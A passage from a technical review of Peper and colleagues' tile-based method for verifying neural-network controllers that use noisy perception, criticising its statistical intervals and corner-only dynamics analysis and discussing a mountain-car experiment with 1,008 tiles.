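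The first part of the method has a similar gap. The printed algorithm divides the permitted error among the possible estimates in one tile but not among the tiles, so the stated confidence applies to each tile separately. It also gives no interval to estimates that never occurred in the data, which makes them impossible in the model. Both problems are easy to fix, but the fixes widen the intervals and lower the verified probability.

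The treatment of the dynamics is harder to repair. The algorithm moves only the corners of each tile to find the possible next states. This can miss outcomes when the controller is a neural network, because the network's action may change in the middle of a tile. Peper and colleagues report that their models covered all the simulated runs, but this does not prove that the models cover every possible run. Smaller tiles reduce the problem and can give much better bounds. In one test, reducing the tile width from 1 to 0.75 raised the verified probability of success from 0.036 to 0.695.

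However, smaller tiles make the model larger, and each tile needs its own data. In a second experiment, a car has to gain momentum to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy images. The model has 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions, and the verified probability of reaching the top within 200 steps is 0.9991 from some starting states. In the two such states that Peper and colleagues give as examples, the car is already near the top and moving towards it at close to full speed. They name scalability as the main limitation of their method and suggest using small tiles only where needed.
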